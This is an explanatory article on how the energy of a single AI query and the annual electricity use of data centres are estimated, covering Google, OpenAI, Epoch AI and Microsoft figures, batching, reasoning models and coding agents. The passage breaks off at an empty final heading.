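# The energy cost of one AI query and the electricity use of data centres: how the two are measured and communicated

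## What does each measure count?

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT. People who write about AI's electricity use rely on two very different figures. The first is the energy used by a single query, meaning one message to an AI system and its response. Most recent estimates for a typical text query are around 0.3 watt-hours. The second is the electricity that all the world's data centres use in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, puts this at about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 in its report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

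The 0.3 watt-hours given for one AI query would run a 10-watt light bulb for just under two minutes. The yearly total for data centres is more than a million billion times as large. Both figures can be right, because the first covers a single query and the second covers all the work data centres do in a year.

### Power, energy and the units

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour and 240 Wh in a day. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion.

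The average US household uses 10,500 kWh of electricity a year, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is a little over 28,000 Wh a day, and one query at 0.3 Wh is about a hundred-thousandth of it. A gigawatt-hour would supply about 95 such households for a year, a terawatt-hour about 95,000, and 485 TWh about 46 million.

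Power and energy are easy to confuse because companies usually describe a data centre by its power, in megawatts or gigawatts, while annual statistics give energy. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) convert power to energy for a 30-megawatt data centre. Running constantly at 80% of capacity, it uses just under 0.6 GWh a day (30 megawatts × 0.8 × 24 hours). By the same arithmetic, 485 TWh over a year (8,760 hours) is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts.

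### A prompt's path through a data centre

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works with tokens, which are pieces of text such as "un-", "break" and "able" (Garland and Heneghan, 2026, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*). A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 100-word message is roughly 130 tokens.

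When the message reaches the data centre, software sends it to a machine that holds several AI accelerators, which are chips that do very many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together and store the intermediate results. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, from memory, and this takes up most of the decoding time, rather than arithmetic. Decoding draws less power than prefill but lasts much longer.

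In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured the energy used to read and write tokens on two small open models. They ran one request at a time and sampled the chip's power every millisecond. With efficient serving software and an input of about 1,000 tokens, writing one token took about 850 times as much energy as reading one. At 112,000 input tokens, the ratio was about 750. With less efficient software, it was only 150 to 230, because reading used much more energy. Commercial services run many requests together, which should narrow the gap because the requests share the energy used to fetch the parameters.

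For ordinary messages, then, the length of the answer largely determines the energy used. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports an almost perfectly linear relationship between the number of output tokens and total energy, with a negligible contribution from prefill. Prefill matters more for very long inputs. If writing a token takes 750 times as much energy as reading one, reading 112,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes as much energy as writing 150. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that prefill is becoming more important as AI systems process increasingly long inputs.

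The accelerators account for only part of the electricity. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, broke down the 0.24 Wh that they reported for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025:

| Part of the data centre | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 Wh |
| Processor and memory of the host computer, which feeds the accelerators | 0.06 Wh |
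| Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The authors all work for Google, which has an interest in a low figure, and the figure is based on the company's internal measurements. Still, anyone making another estimate has to decide whether to include each of the same components.

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google reports a PUE of 1.09 for its data centres, so they use 9 Wh on overhead for every 100 Wh that reaches the computers. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient data centres run by the largest cloud companies, and over 30% in less efficient ones that businesses run for themselves.

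A measurement boundary is the list of equipment and activities whose energy a figure includes. Google's boundary leaves out the networks between the user and the data centre, the user's phone or laptop, and the energy used to create the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for Epoch AI, gives a figure of 0.6 Wh for the reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. This figure does include a share of the energy used to develop the model.

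### Training, inference and the rest of the internet

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer queries. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2026), cites a reported 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is about as much energy as a trillion queries at 0.3 Wh each. Ostrovsky points out that companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run. The annual total for data centres includes all of this energy, but Google's per-prompt figure does not.

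The annual total also includes much that is unrelated to chatbots, such as video streaming, online maps, banking and messaging. According to IEA figures reported by Ritchie, AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, and all other data centres used more than twice that. An AI-focused data centre is one built mainly for AI chips, so the figures divide electricity use by building, not by task. The same building may train a new model, answer chatbot queries and generate video, and some AI work runs in ordinary data centres.

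### Median and mean

Suppose five people send one query each, and the queries use 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0 Wh. The last person asked for a long analysis. The median is the middle value when the queries are ordered by energy use, here 0.3 Wh. The mean is the total divided by the number of queries, here 5.0 Wh divided by five, or 1.0 Wh. The one long query makes the mean more than three times the median.

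Multiplying the mean by five gives the 5.0 Wh that the five people used, because the mean is the total divided by the number of queries. Multiplying the median by five gives 1.5 Wh, less than a third of that total, so only the mean can be used to calculate a total from a per-query figure. The median is the better guide to what most of the five people used, since nobody in the example sent a query that used close to 1.0 Wh.

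Real queries seem to follow this pattern. Garland and Heneghan simulated a mixture of requests, from casual chat to hard problem-solving, and got a median of 0.297 Wh and a mean of 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. The mixture is their assumption, so the ratio could be quite different for another group of users, but a small number of very long queries will always raise the mean more than the median. Oviedo and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use about 0.7 GWh. If a tenth of the queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh by their estimate, while the median energy per query would barely change.

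Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme prompts would pull the mean away from a typical user's experience, but they calculated it in an unusual way. They worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along the ranking until they reached the halfway point. The published 0.24 Wh is the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the energy use of the models higher up the ranking could double without changing that figure.

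In everyday use, "average" can refer to either the mean or the median. In the strict sense, the average energy per query is the mean, which is the total energy a service uses divided by the number of queries it serves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how the company had calculated that figure.

### Average and marginal energy

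Marginal energy is the extra energy a service uses because someone sends one more query. If E(N) is the energy needed to serve N queries, the average energy per query is E(N)/N and the marginal energy of the next query is E(N+1) − E(N).

The average energy per query differs from the energy an extra query adds because much of the equipment draws power whether or not anyone is using it. A machine might draw 3,000 watts when idle and 5,000 watts while answering 10,000 queries an hour. The average is then 0.5 Wh per query, but the queries add only 0.2 Wh each, because the machine would have used 3,000 Wh in that hour anyway. If extra traffic forces the company to switch on a second machine, the query that triggers the switch adds far more than either figure.

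Batching, the practice of processing many users' queries on the same chips at once, makes marginal energy hard to measure because the power meter records only the whole batch. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) took groups of eight requests, ran all 255 possible combinations within each group, subtracted the chip's idle power, and compared the energy used with and without each request. A request's marginal energy depends on which other requests are already running. For example, if request A uses 10 joules alone (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules), request B uses 6 alone, and the two together use 12, then A adds 6 joules when B is already running, and B adds 2 when A is. These marginal amounts total 8 joules, which leaves 4 of the 12 joules unassigned to either request.

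Luo and colleagues divided the full 12 joules using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the energy each request adds over every order in which the requests could have joined. In the example, it assigns 8 joules to A and 4 to B. They then tested the simpler and more common method of dividing a batch's energy by token counts, and found that it assigned roughly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. Different allocation rules give the same request different values, even with perfect meters, so *GreenPassport* (2026), a proposal for carbon accounting of individual requests, would require providers to declare which rule they use.

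### Which questions each measure can answer

The per-query figure is the right one for a person choosing between everyday activities. Ostrovsky calculates that 0.6 Wh is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds, and that an average US household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. The comparison works only if the figure matches the task. The IEA warns that generating video, or having an AI system carry out a long job on its own, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Strictly speaking, someone deciding whether to send one more message also needs to know the marginal energy, which the published figures do not give.

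People making decisions about power grids, electricity prices and emissions need totals. A grid operator needs to know how much power data centres will draw, where and when, which a figure of 0.3 Wh per query doesn't show. Even the world total is too coarse for this, because data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but more than 20% of Ireland's, according to Ritchie. The effect on prices is also local. The IEA expects that prices may rise where new data centres require new power stations and lines, and may fall where there is spare capacity.

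Emissions depend on the total electricity used and on how each grid generates it. Garland and Heneghan list 0.041 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh for France and 0.671 kg for India, so emissions from the same computing are about sixteen times as high in India as in France.

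## How is the energy of one prompt estimated?

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot attach power meters to the machines that run ChatGPT or Gemini, so they estimate the energy of a prompt indirectly. Some start from the specifications of the chips, and others from how fast a chatbot answers. Others run open models, which anyone can download, and meter their own machines. Google has metered the machines that run Gemini while they handled users' prompts. Most recent figures for an ordinary text prompt to a large model lie between 0.2 and 0.6 Wh, but they cover different models, answer lengths and equipment.

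### Calculating from chip specifications

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the energy of a query to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the model's size. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters to write each token and that a typical answer has 500 tokens, or nearly 400 words. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the answer takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 100 trillion operations.
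2. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, can do 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed it would need about 0.1 seconds.
3. Chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 10% of full speed, the answer takes one second of chip time.
4. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, it draws 1,050 watts.
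5. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 0.3 Wh.

The result depends heavily on the assumption in the third step that the chips reach 10% of full speed. At 5%, generating the answer would use twice as much energy. Epoch AI checked the assumption against the prices charged by companies that run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent, so a million tokens would have cost 22 cents at full speed. The companies charged $3.50 on average, about sixteen times as much. This suggests that their chips ran at about 6% of full speed if the companies made no profit, and faster if they did.

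Other inputs probably raise the estimate. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the average answer had fewer than 270 tokens, and 100 billion parameters is at the high end of what Epoch AI thought likely. Different assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh. The older, widely quoted figure of 3 Wh came from the same kind of calculation, but assumed 2,000-token answers and less efficient chips.

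### Calculating from measured throughput

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft replace the guess about chip speed with a measurement. Throughput is the number of tokens a server writes per second for all its users together, and software developers publish it for many open models. In a slightly simplified form, the formula is:

E = (PUE / 3.6) × P × L / T

Here E is the energy in watt-hours, P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer and T is the throughput. Dividing L by T gives the server time in seconds. Multiplying that by P gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours.

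A server with eight H100 chips draws at most 10.2 kW, and 70% of that is 7.14 kW. If the server generates 2,300 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.93 kilojoules, or 0.26 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.31 Wh.

Throughput varies far more between models than power or PUE does. The table applies the same formula to published throughputs for H100 servers, measured with 500-token inputs and 2,000-token answers. DeepSeek-R1 needs ten chips, so its server draws more power.

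| Open model | Tokens per second | Energy for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21,400 | 0.03 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14,600 | 0.05 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B | 5,200 | 0.14 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,700 | 0.20 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,300 | 0.67 Wh |

Published throughputs differ even for the same model. Another test of Llama 3.1 405B, with the same number of chips and the same input and answer lengths, reached only 2,050 tokens a second, which gives 0.35 Wh. Throughput also falls when the answer is short compared with the input, because the server spends more of its time processing the input. With 2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens, Llama 3.1 405B generated about 450 tokens a second.

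To allow for this variety, Oviedo and colleagues simulated 10,000 queries, drawing answer length, server power and PUE at random from plausible ranges. The median answer had 300 tokens, and half of the answers had between 129 and 618. For the three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 Wh, while a quarter used less than 0.16 Wh and a quarter used more than 0.60 Wh. This spread mostly reflects differences between queries and between models, so it is not a margin of error around 0.31 Wh.

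The simulation assumes a server that is always busy. When Oviedo and colleagues estimate the energy use of a whole service, they add 31% for networks, quiet hours and spare machines. The same addition would raise the median to about 0.41 Wh. Microsoft sells AI services and benefits from a low estimate, but the inputs are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation with different values.

One weakness of this formula is that it leaves out the model's design, so it needs new throughput measurements for every model. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that uses design features instead, such as the number and width of the model's layers. On 13 open models, it predicted the energy used by the chips with an average error of 12%. OpenAI and Google don't publish these design details for their leading models, so outsiders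 cannot use it to estimate the energy use of ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Inferring energy from response speed

Anyone can time a chatbot's answers, even if the company reveals nothing about it. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) used public speed tests to estimate how much energy 30 models use per prompt. They multiplied the time from sending a prompt to the end of the answer by the power they attributed to one request and by the PUE.

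The power is the uncertain part of the estimate. For GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues assumed a server with eight H100 or similar chips that answers eight requests at once. Each request then accounts for about 6% of the server's maximum power, or roughly 0.7 kW with cooling and other overhead. They estimate that a 100-token prompt with a 300-token answer uses 0.42 Wh, or about two seconds of answering at that power. Their standard deviation of 0.13 Wh covers only the variation in speed and power draw under these assumptions, not the possibility that OpenAI uses other chips or much larger batches.

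Jegham and colleagues argue that companies keep batches below 16 so that users do not have to wait, and that the response times they saw fit batches of that size. But a slower answer can use less energy. Suppose a server answering one person at a time draws 4 kW and writes 100 tokens a second. A 300-token answer takes 3 seconds and uses 3.3 Wh. Now suppose the server answers 64 people at once, draws 7 kW and writes 40 tokens a second for each of them. Each answer takes 7.5 seconds but uses only 0.23 Wh, because the server's energy use is divided among 64 answers. An outsider who timed both servers and assumed the same batch size would conclude that the second used more energy per answer, when it used less than a tenth as much.

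The results for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, may contain this error. GPT-4o mini answered more slowly than GPT-4o, so Jegham and colleagues inferred that OpenAI runs it on older, less efficient chips and estimated that it uses the same 0.42 Wh as GPT-4o. Epoch AI points out that a company can also cut a model's running costs by generating text more slowly, in which case GPT-4o mini could use much less energy than GPT-4o.

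Jegham and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B uses 1.99 Wh for a 300-token answer, but a laboratory test listed by Oviedo and colleagues recorded 0.21 Wh for slightly longer answers. The test metered only the chips, but even if the rest of the data centre added 70%, the estimate would still be more than five times as high. Some of the gap could be real, since a company with few customers for a model may run it less efficiently than a laboratory does.

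Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested the method on two small models from the French company Mistral, which they could run on their own chips and also use through Mistral's commercial service. With the smaller model, the service finished 100 prompts in about 12 minutes, while the fastest of their own chips took 26. However, the service wrote only about a third as many tokens, and per token it was slower than their newest chips. Total response time is therefore a poor guide to energy unless the researcher also counts the tokens. Krupp and colleagues could suggest which chips Mistral probably used, based on the time per token, but could not confirm it.

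### Laboratory benchmarks and the effect of batching

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard test that can be repeated on many models. The researchers run open models on H100 and older A100 chips with the kind of software that commercial services use. They send a large set of requests, wait until the batch is full, and record the energy the chips use while it stays full. To estimate the energy per answer, they divide that energy by the number of tokens written in the same period and multiply by the average number of tokens in an answer.

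The third version of the benchmark gives 0.04 Wh for an answer from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.21 Wh for one from Llama 3.1 405B, according to Oviedo and colleagues. These figures are measured, so they don't depend on assumptions about batch size or chip speed. They leave out the energy used by the host computer, idle machines and cooling, and they apply to a server that is always busy.

The benchmark also shows that a chip's rated power is an unreliable guide to its real consumption. Chung and colleagues found that estimates from rated power were nearly always too high, in the worst case by a factor of 4.1, because chips rarely draw their maximum. By contrast, Krupp and colleagues' estimates, at 90% of rated power, were 16% to 43% below what their monitoring software recorded, a difference they attribute to components around the chip.

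A smaller model does not always use less energy per request. Chung and colleagues compared two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion, and found that Phi-3 Small could use less energy per request in large batches. Phi-3 Mini needs three times as much memory to store the intermediate results of each conversation, so fewer conversations fit on the chip at once.

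AI Energy Score, a rating scheme from the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, also meters H100 chips but sends them one request at a time. This makes models easy to compare but produces much higher figures. Llama 3.1 70B uses 1.72 Wh in this test, roughly forty times the 0.04 Wh from the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, although the two tests differ in software and prompts as well as batching.

Batching greatly reduces the energy per token because the requests in a batch share the energy used to fetch the model's parameters. A server handling one request produces a single token from each fetch, while a server handling 64 requests at once produces 64 tokens from the same fetch. The chips draw more power with the larger batch, but far less than 64 times as much.

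Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates without batching and other standard techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. They base the range on three comparisons with their own simulation, after adjusting the older figures to the more compact number format that they assume:

| Open model | Source of the older figure | Without batching | Microsoft's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI Energy Score | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
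| Mixtral 8x22B | IEA | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | IEA | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh |

There are only three comparisons, and they use Microsoft's own estimates as the benchmark, but independent measurements are consistent with them. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy use of several families of open models at batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. The smallest batches used two to three times as much energy per token as the largest, and most of the saving was reached by a batch size of 256. The study did not test batches smaller than 32, where fewer requests share the energy used to fetch the parameters and each added request therefore reduces the others' share by more.

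In an experiment by Krupp and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters, run in batches of only eight, used about 3.9 joules per token on an H100. A busy server running Llama 3.1 405B uses about 2 joules per token at the throughput in the table above, although the model is nearly sixty times as large. Differences in software and number format account for part of the gap in energy use.

High figures can still be right for a little-used model. Epoch AI describes a test of BLOOM, an open research model, which handled 558 requests an hour without batching and used about 4 Wh for each. A university or small company that runs its own model for a few users may also use this much energy per request. Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that a model on a home computer also usually needs more energy per token than one in a data centre.

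### Metering a working fleet

Elsworth and colleagues at Google used measurements from the company's own machines, so they did not need to guess the chips, the batch size or the length of the answers. They listed all the models behind the Gemini assistant, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran them. They recorded the power at the machines' power supplies and the time each machine spent active or idle. They then added the data centre's overhead and divided the total energy used over a period of at least a day by the number of prompts in that period.

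The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh of the resulting 0.24 Wh, so counting only the chips would give the lower figure.

Elsworth and colleagues also publish a figure of 0.10 Wh, which they present as the result of a narrower, more conventional method. It counts only the energy used by the chips, and only in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a laboratory test on busy machines. Counting only the chips lowers the estimate from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and using only those data centres lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

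Google's breakdown can be used to adjust estimates that cover only the chips. By its figures, the total energy is about 1.7 times that of the chips alone, which would raise the ML.ENERGY benchmark's 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B to about 0.36 Wh. *MIT Technology Review* had doubled the ML.ENERGY results when it reported them, to allow for everything else. Google's ratio may be too low for other companies because it comes from Google's own chips and unusually efficient data centres.

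Because Google's "median" is the average for the model that served the middle prompt, it can be far below the average over all prompts. Suppose that three models share the work:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 Wh |
| Medium | 30% | 0.24 Wh |
| Large | 30% | 2.00 Wh |

The middle prompt goes to the medium model, so the published figure would be 0.24 Wh, while the average over all prompts would be 0.71 Wh. The 0.24 Wh is an average of the short and long prompts that the medium model answered, so more or fewer than half of all prompts could use less energy than that. Calculating a true median would require the energy of each prompt, but Google's meters measure whole machines that serve many prompts together.

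Elsworth and colleagues do not publish the number of prompts, their typical length or the share that each model handled, so nobody outside Google can check the result. The figure also goes out of date quickly, since Google reports that it had fallen 33-fold in a year.

### What the company figures and later estimates include

Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query in a blog post in June 2025. He did not state whether the company had measured or estimated it, which models and chips it covered, how long the answers were, or whether "average" meant the mean. He also did not state which parts of a data centre's energy use the figure included. If it covered only the chips, applying Google's ratio would give a full figure of nearly 0.6 Wh. If it covered everything that Google counts, it would be about 40% above Google's figure, but the two are not directly comparable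 if OpenAI's is a mean, because Google's is a median.

Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh is higher than the 2025 estimate partly because it includes a share of development energy. Ostrovsky does not publish the calculation or the size of that share. The guide's estimate of the arithmetic for an answer is roughly 100 trillion operations, the same as in the 2025 calculation. If writing the answer also still took 0.3 Wh, development would account for the other 0.3 Wh.

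A rough calculation gives training's share of the energy per message. According to Epoch AI, training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 GWh. ChatGPT users were sending about a billion messages a day. If the training energy is spread over nine months of messages at that rate, it adds 0.18 Wh to each one. Over eighteen months, it adds 0.09 Wh. Counting experiments and unreleased models would raise the share, and counting queries from other products that use the same model would lower it.

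Mistral took a different approach in July 2025, with a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. Elsworth and colleagues report that the company estimates a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water. Converting the emissions into watt-hours depends on the carbon intensity of the electricity. The 1.14 grams would correspond to 28 Wh with French electricity and 1.7 Wh with Indian electricity. Both conversions ignore the emissions from making the equipment, which a life-cycle assessment also counts.

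Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is also hard to compare with Mistral's because Google deducts the clean energy it buys, which lowers its emissions per kWh from 345 grams to 94. Without the deduction, the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt would cause about 0.08 grams of emissions instead of 0.02.

The main energy figures differ in what they cover:

| Source | Query | Energy | What the figure includes |
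|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | 0.3 Wh | Chips, host, overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Large open models, typically 300 tokens | 0.31 Wh | Chips, host, overhead |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300-token answer | 0.42 Wh | Chips, host, overhead |
| Chung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B, 367 tokens on average | 0.21 Wh | Chips |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B, no batching | 1.72 Wh | Chips |
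| Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini, Google's median | 0.24 Wh | Chips, host, idle machines, overhead |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, "average" query | 0.34 Wh | Not disclosed |
| Ostrovsky | Free chatbot, 100-word message | 0.6 Wh | Running the model and a share of development |

Several of these figures are close to 0.3 Wh, but they agree less well than they seem to. Epoch AI assumed 500-token answers. For 300 tokens, its method would give 0.18 Wh, less than half the 0.42 Wh that Jegham and colleagues estimated for the same model. The outside estimates are also not fully independent. All three use Nvidia's eight-chip server, which draws at most 10.2 kW, and both Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues take the 70% power level partly from the same study by Microsoft researchers. If that study is unrepresentative, both estimates are too high or both are too low.

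The better evidence that an ordinary prompt uses tenths of a watt-hour, rather than several, comes from metering. Chung and colleagues, who are university researchers, metered open models on Nvidia chips, while Google metered its own models on its own chips. The two measurements were independent and both gave results well below 1 Wh, but neither covered ChatGPT.

### Estimates and disclosures in 2026

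Publications later in 2026 still used the same company figures. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* repeats the figure of a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt, according to the newsletter article *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. In late October, Adolf used Google's 0.24 Wh and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh, both from 2025, for the energy used by an ordinary answer. Both companies have since replaced the models that these figures describe.

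Outside researchers have tried to estimate the energy use of newer closed models by combining laboratory measurements with observed performance. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group released a method called CLEER. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that former AI-industry staff founded the group. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* explains that the group metered open models in more than 2,400 test runs. For each closed model, the group uses the measured power of the open models that perform most like it to estimate a range of energy per token.

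This replaces some of the assumptions in the response-speed method with measurements, but the group still has to guess which open model resembles a closed one. CLEER's estimate covers about as much as Google's, including host computers, idle capacity and cooling. The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so it leaves out the extra energy used by models that tend to write longer answers. Its default PUE is 1.45, an average for US data centres, which makes its estimate for the same computing a third higher than it would be with the 1.09 Google reports for its own data centres.

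## How much more energy do long and automated tasks use?

The estimates of around 0.3 Wh are for one fairly short text answer. A single instruction can also start a long chain of reasoning, run a coding job with hundreds of steps or generate a video. These tasks use about ten to several thousand times as much energy, although each may count as one query.

### Long answers and long inputs

A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before it answers. The user may see little of this text, but the model generates it one token at a time, like any other output. Oviedo and colleagues repeated their simulation for such queries, raising the median output from 300 to 5,000 tokens. The median energy rose 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and a quarter of the queries used more than 7 Wh.

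These figures may be too low for the longest answers. Oviedo and colleagues had speed measurements only for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and assumed that servers maintain the same speed beyond that, but servers slow down as the text grows. Still, a laboratory measurement roughly supports the simulation. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark recorded 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 answers averaging 11,287 tokens, on chips newer than the H100. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on an H100, which, per token, is within about 15% of their own estimate.

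Extra reasoning doesn't always make an answer more accurate. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes a study in which Qwen 2.5, a standard model, was about as accurate as the reasoning model Cogito 70B but caused less than a third of the emissions.

The effect of long inputs is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-4o query uses 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input and 40 Wh with a 100,000-token input. By that estimate, reading 100,000 tokens takes as much energy as writing about 66,000. Ruf and Detyniecki's measurements on small models imply that reading 112,000 tokens takes only as much as writing 150. Batching explains part of the gap, because it saves much more energy on writing than on reading, which already keeps the chips busy. The disagreement matters most for agents, which read far more than they write.

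### Why agents process so many tokens

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many model calls and tool uses after one instruction. A coding agent might search a project's files, read a few, change one, run a test and correct its mistake. Each step needs a new model call. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that every call includes the whole conversation so far, so token use grows with both the number of calls and the length of the conversation.

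Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, each step adds 2,000, and each call processes the whole conversation so far. Over 50 calls, the model processes 50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) tokens, or 3.45 million, although the conversation ends up only about 120,000 tokens long. Over 100 calls, the total is 11.9 million, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the tokens processed.

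The server stores the intermediate results for earlier parts of the conversation in a cache to avoid repeating the same calculations. Reading a token from the cache takes less energy than processing it for the first time, and AI companies charge less for it. However, a cached token still counts as a processed token, and the model reads the stored results again for every new token it generates.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave 500 real software problems to agents running on eight models. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several messages about code, mainly because of the input. They did not measure energy, but the difference in energy should be smaller, since most of an agent's input comes from the cache.

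### Eight weeks of Claude Code

The most detailed public record of one person's agent use comes from Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), he analysed his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 31 May to 25 July. The program saves the exact number of tokens in each model call to logs on the user's computer.

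Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to just over 14,000 model calls, or about 12 per prompt. The calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, nearly 3 million per prompt. The model re-read about 96% of these tokens from the cache, and only 0.4% were output. The logs repeat the same counts on several lines, so he removed the duplicates, which would have made the total 2.2 times too high.

Anthropic has not published the energy its models use per token. Hausfather's central estimate uses rates from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for companies to estimate these emissions. The rates are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, plus 10% for data-centre overhead. The paper's lead author works for Watershed, which sells software for measuring emissions.

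The method has no standard rate for cached tokens. Hausfather assumed that re-reading a token takes 10% as much energy as reading a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and he tried 1% and 25% as limits. Applying these assumptions to his rounded token shares gives the following energy use:

| Type of token | Number | Cached at 1% | Cached at 10% | Cached at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
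| Output | 13 million | 12 kWh | 12 kWh | 12 kWh |
| New input | 115 million | 37 kWh | 37 kWh | 37 kWh |
| Re-read from cache | 3,070 million | 10 kWh | 98 kWh | 246 kWh |
| Total with overhead | 3.2 billion | 65 kWh | 162 kWh | 325 kWh |

Hausfather's own estimate is about 170 kWh, with a range of roughly 70 to 330 kWh. The table shows that changing only the assumption about cached tokens can produce almost the whole range. He also tried two other sets of rates, and both gave results within the range. However, both sets also assume that a cached token uses about 10% as much energy as a new one, so they do not test that assumption.

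Dividing 170 kWh by Hausfather's 1,138 prompts gives a mean of about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. This is about 600 times Google's 0.24 Wh for a chat prompt, although Google's figure is a median. It is about 190 times the mean of 0.8 Wh in Garland and Heneghan's simulation of mixed requests. Fast Company Middle East reported Hausfather's figure as a median, and in kilowatt-hours instead of watt-hours.

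If the eight weeks were typical, a year of this use would take about 1.1 megawatt-hours (0.4 to 2.2), or a tenth of the electricity an average US household uses in a year. Hausfather estimates that generating this electricity with the average US mix would emit 370 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about half as much as a return flight in economy from San Francisco to New York and about 2% of the average American's yearly emissions.

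### How much energy does re-reading take?

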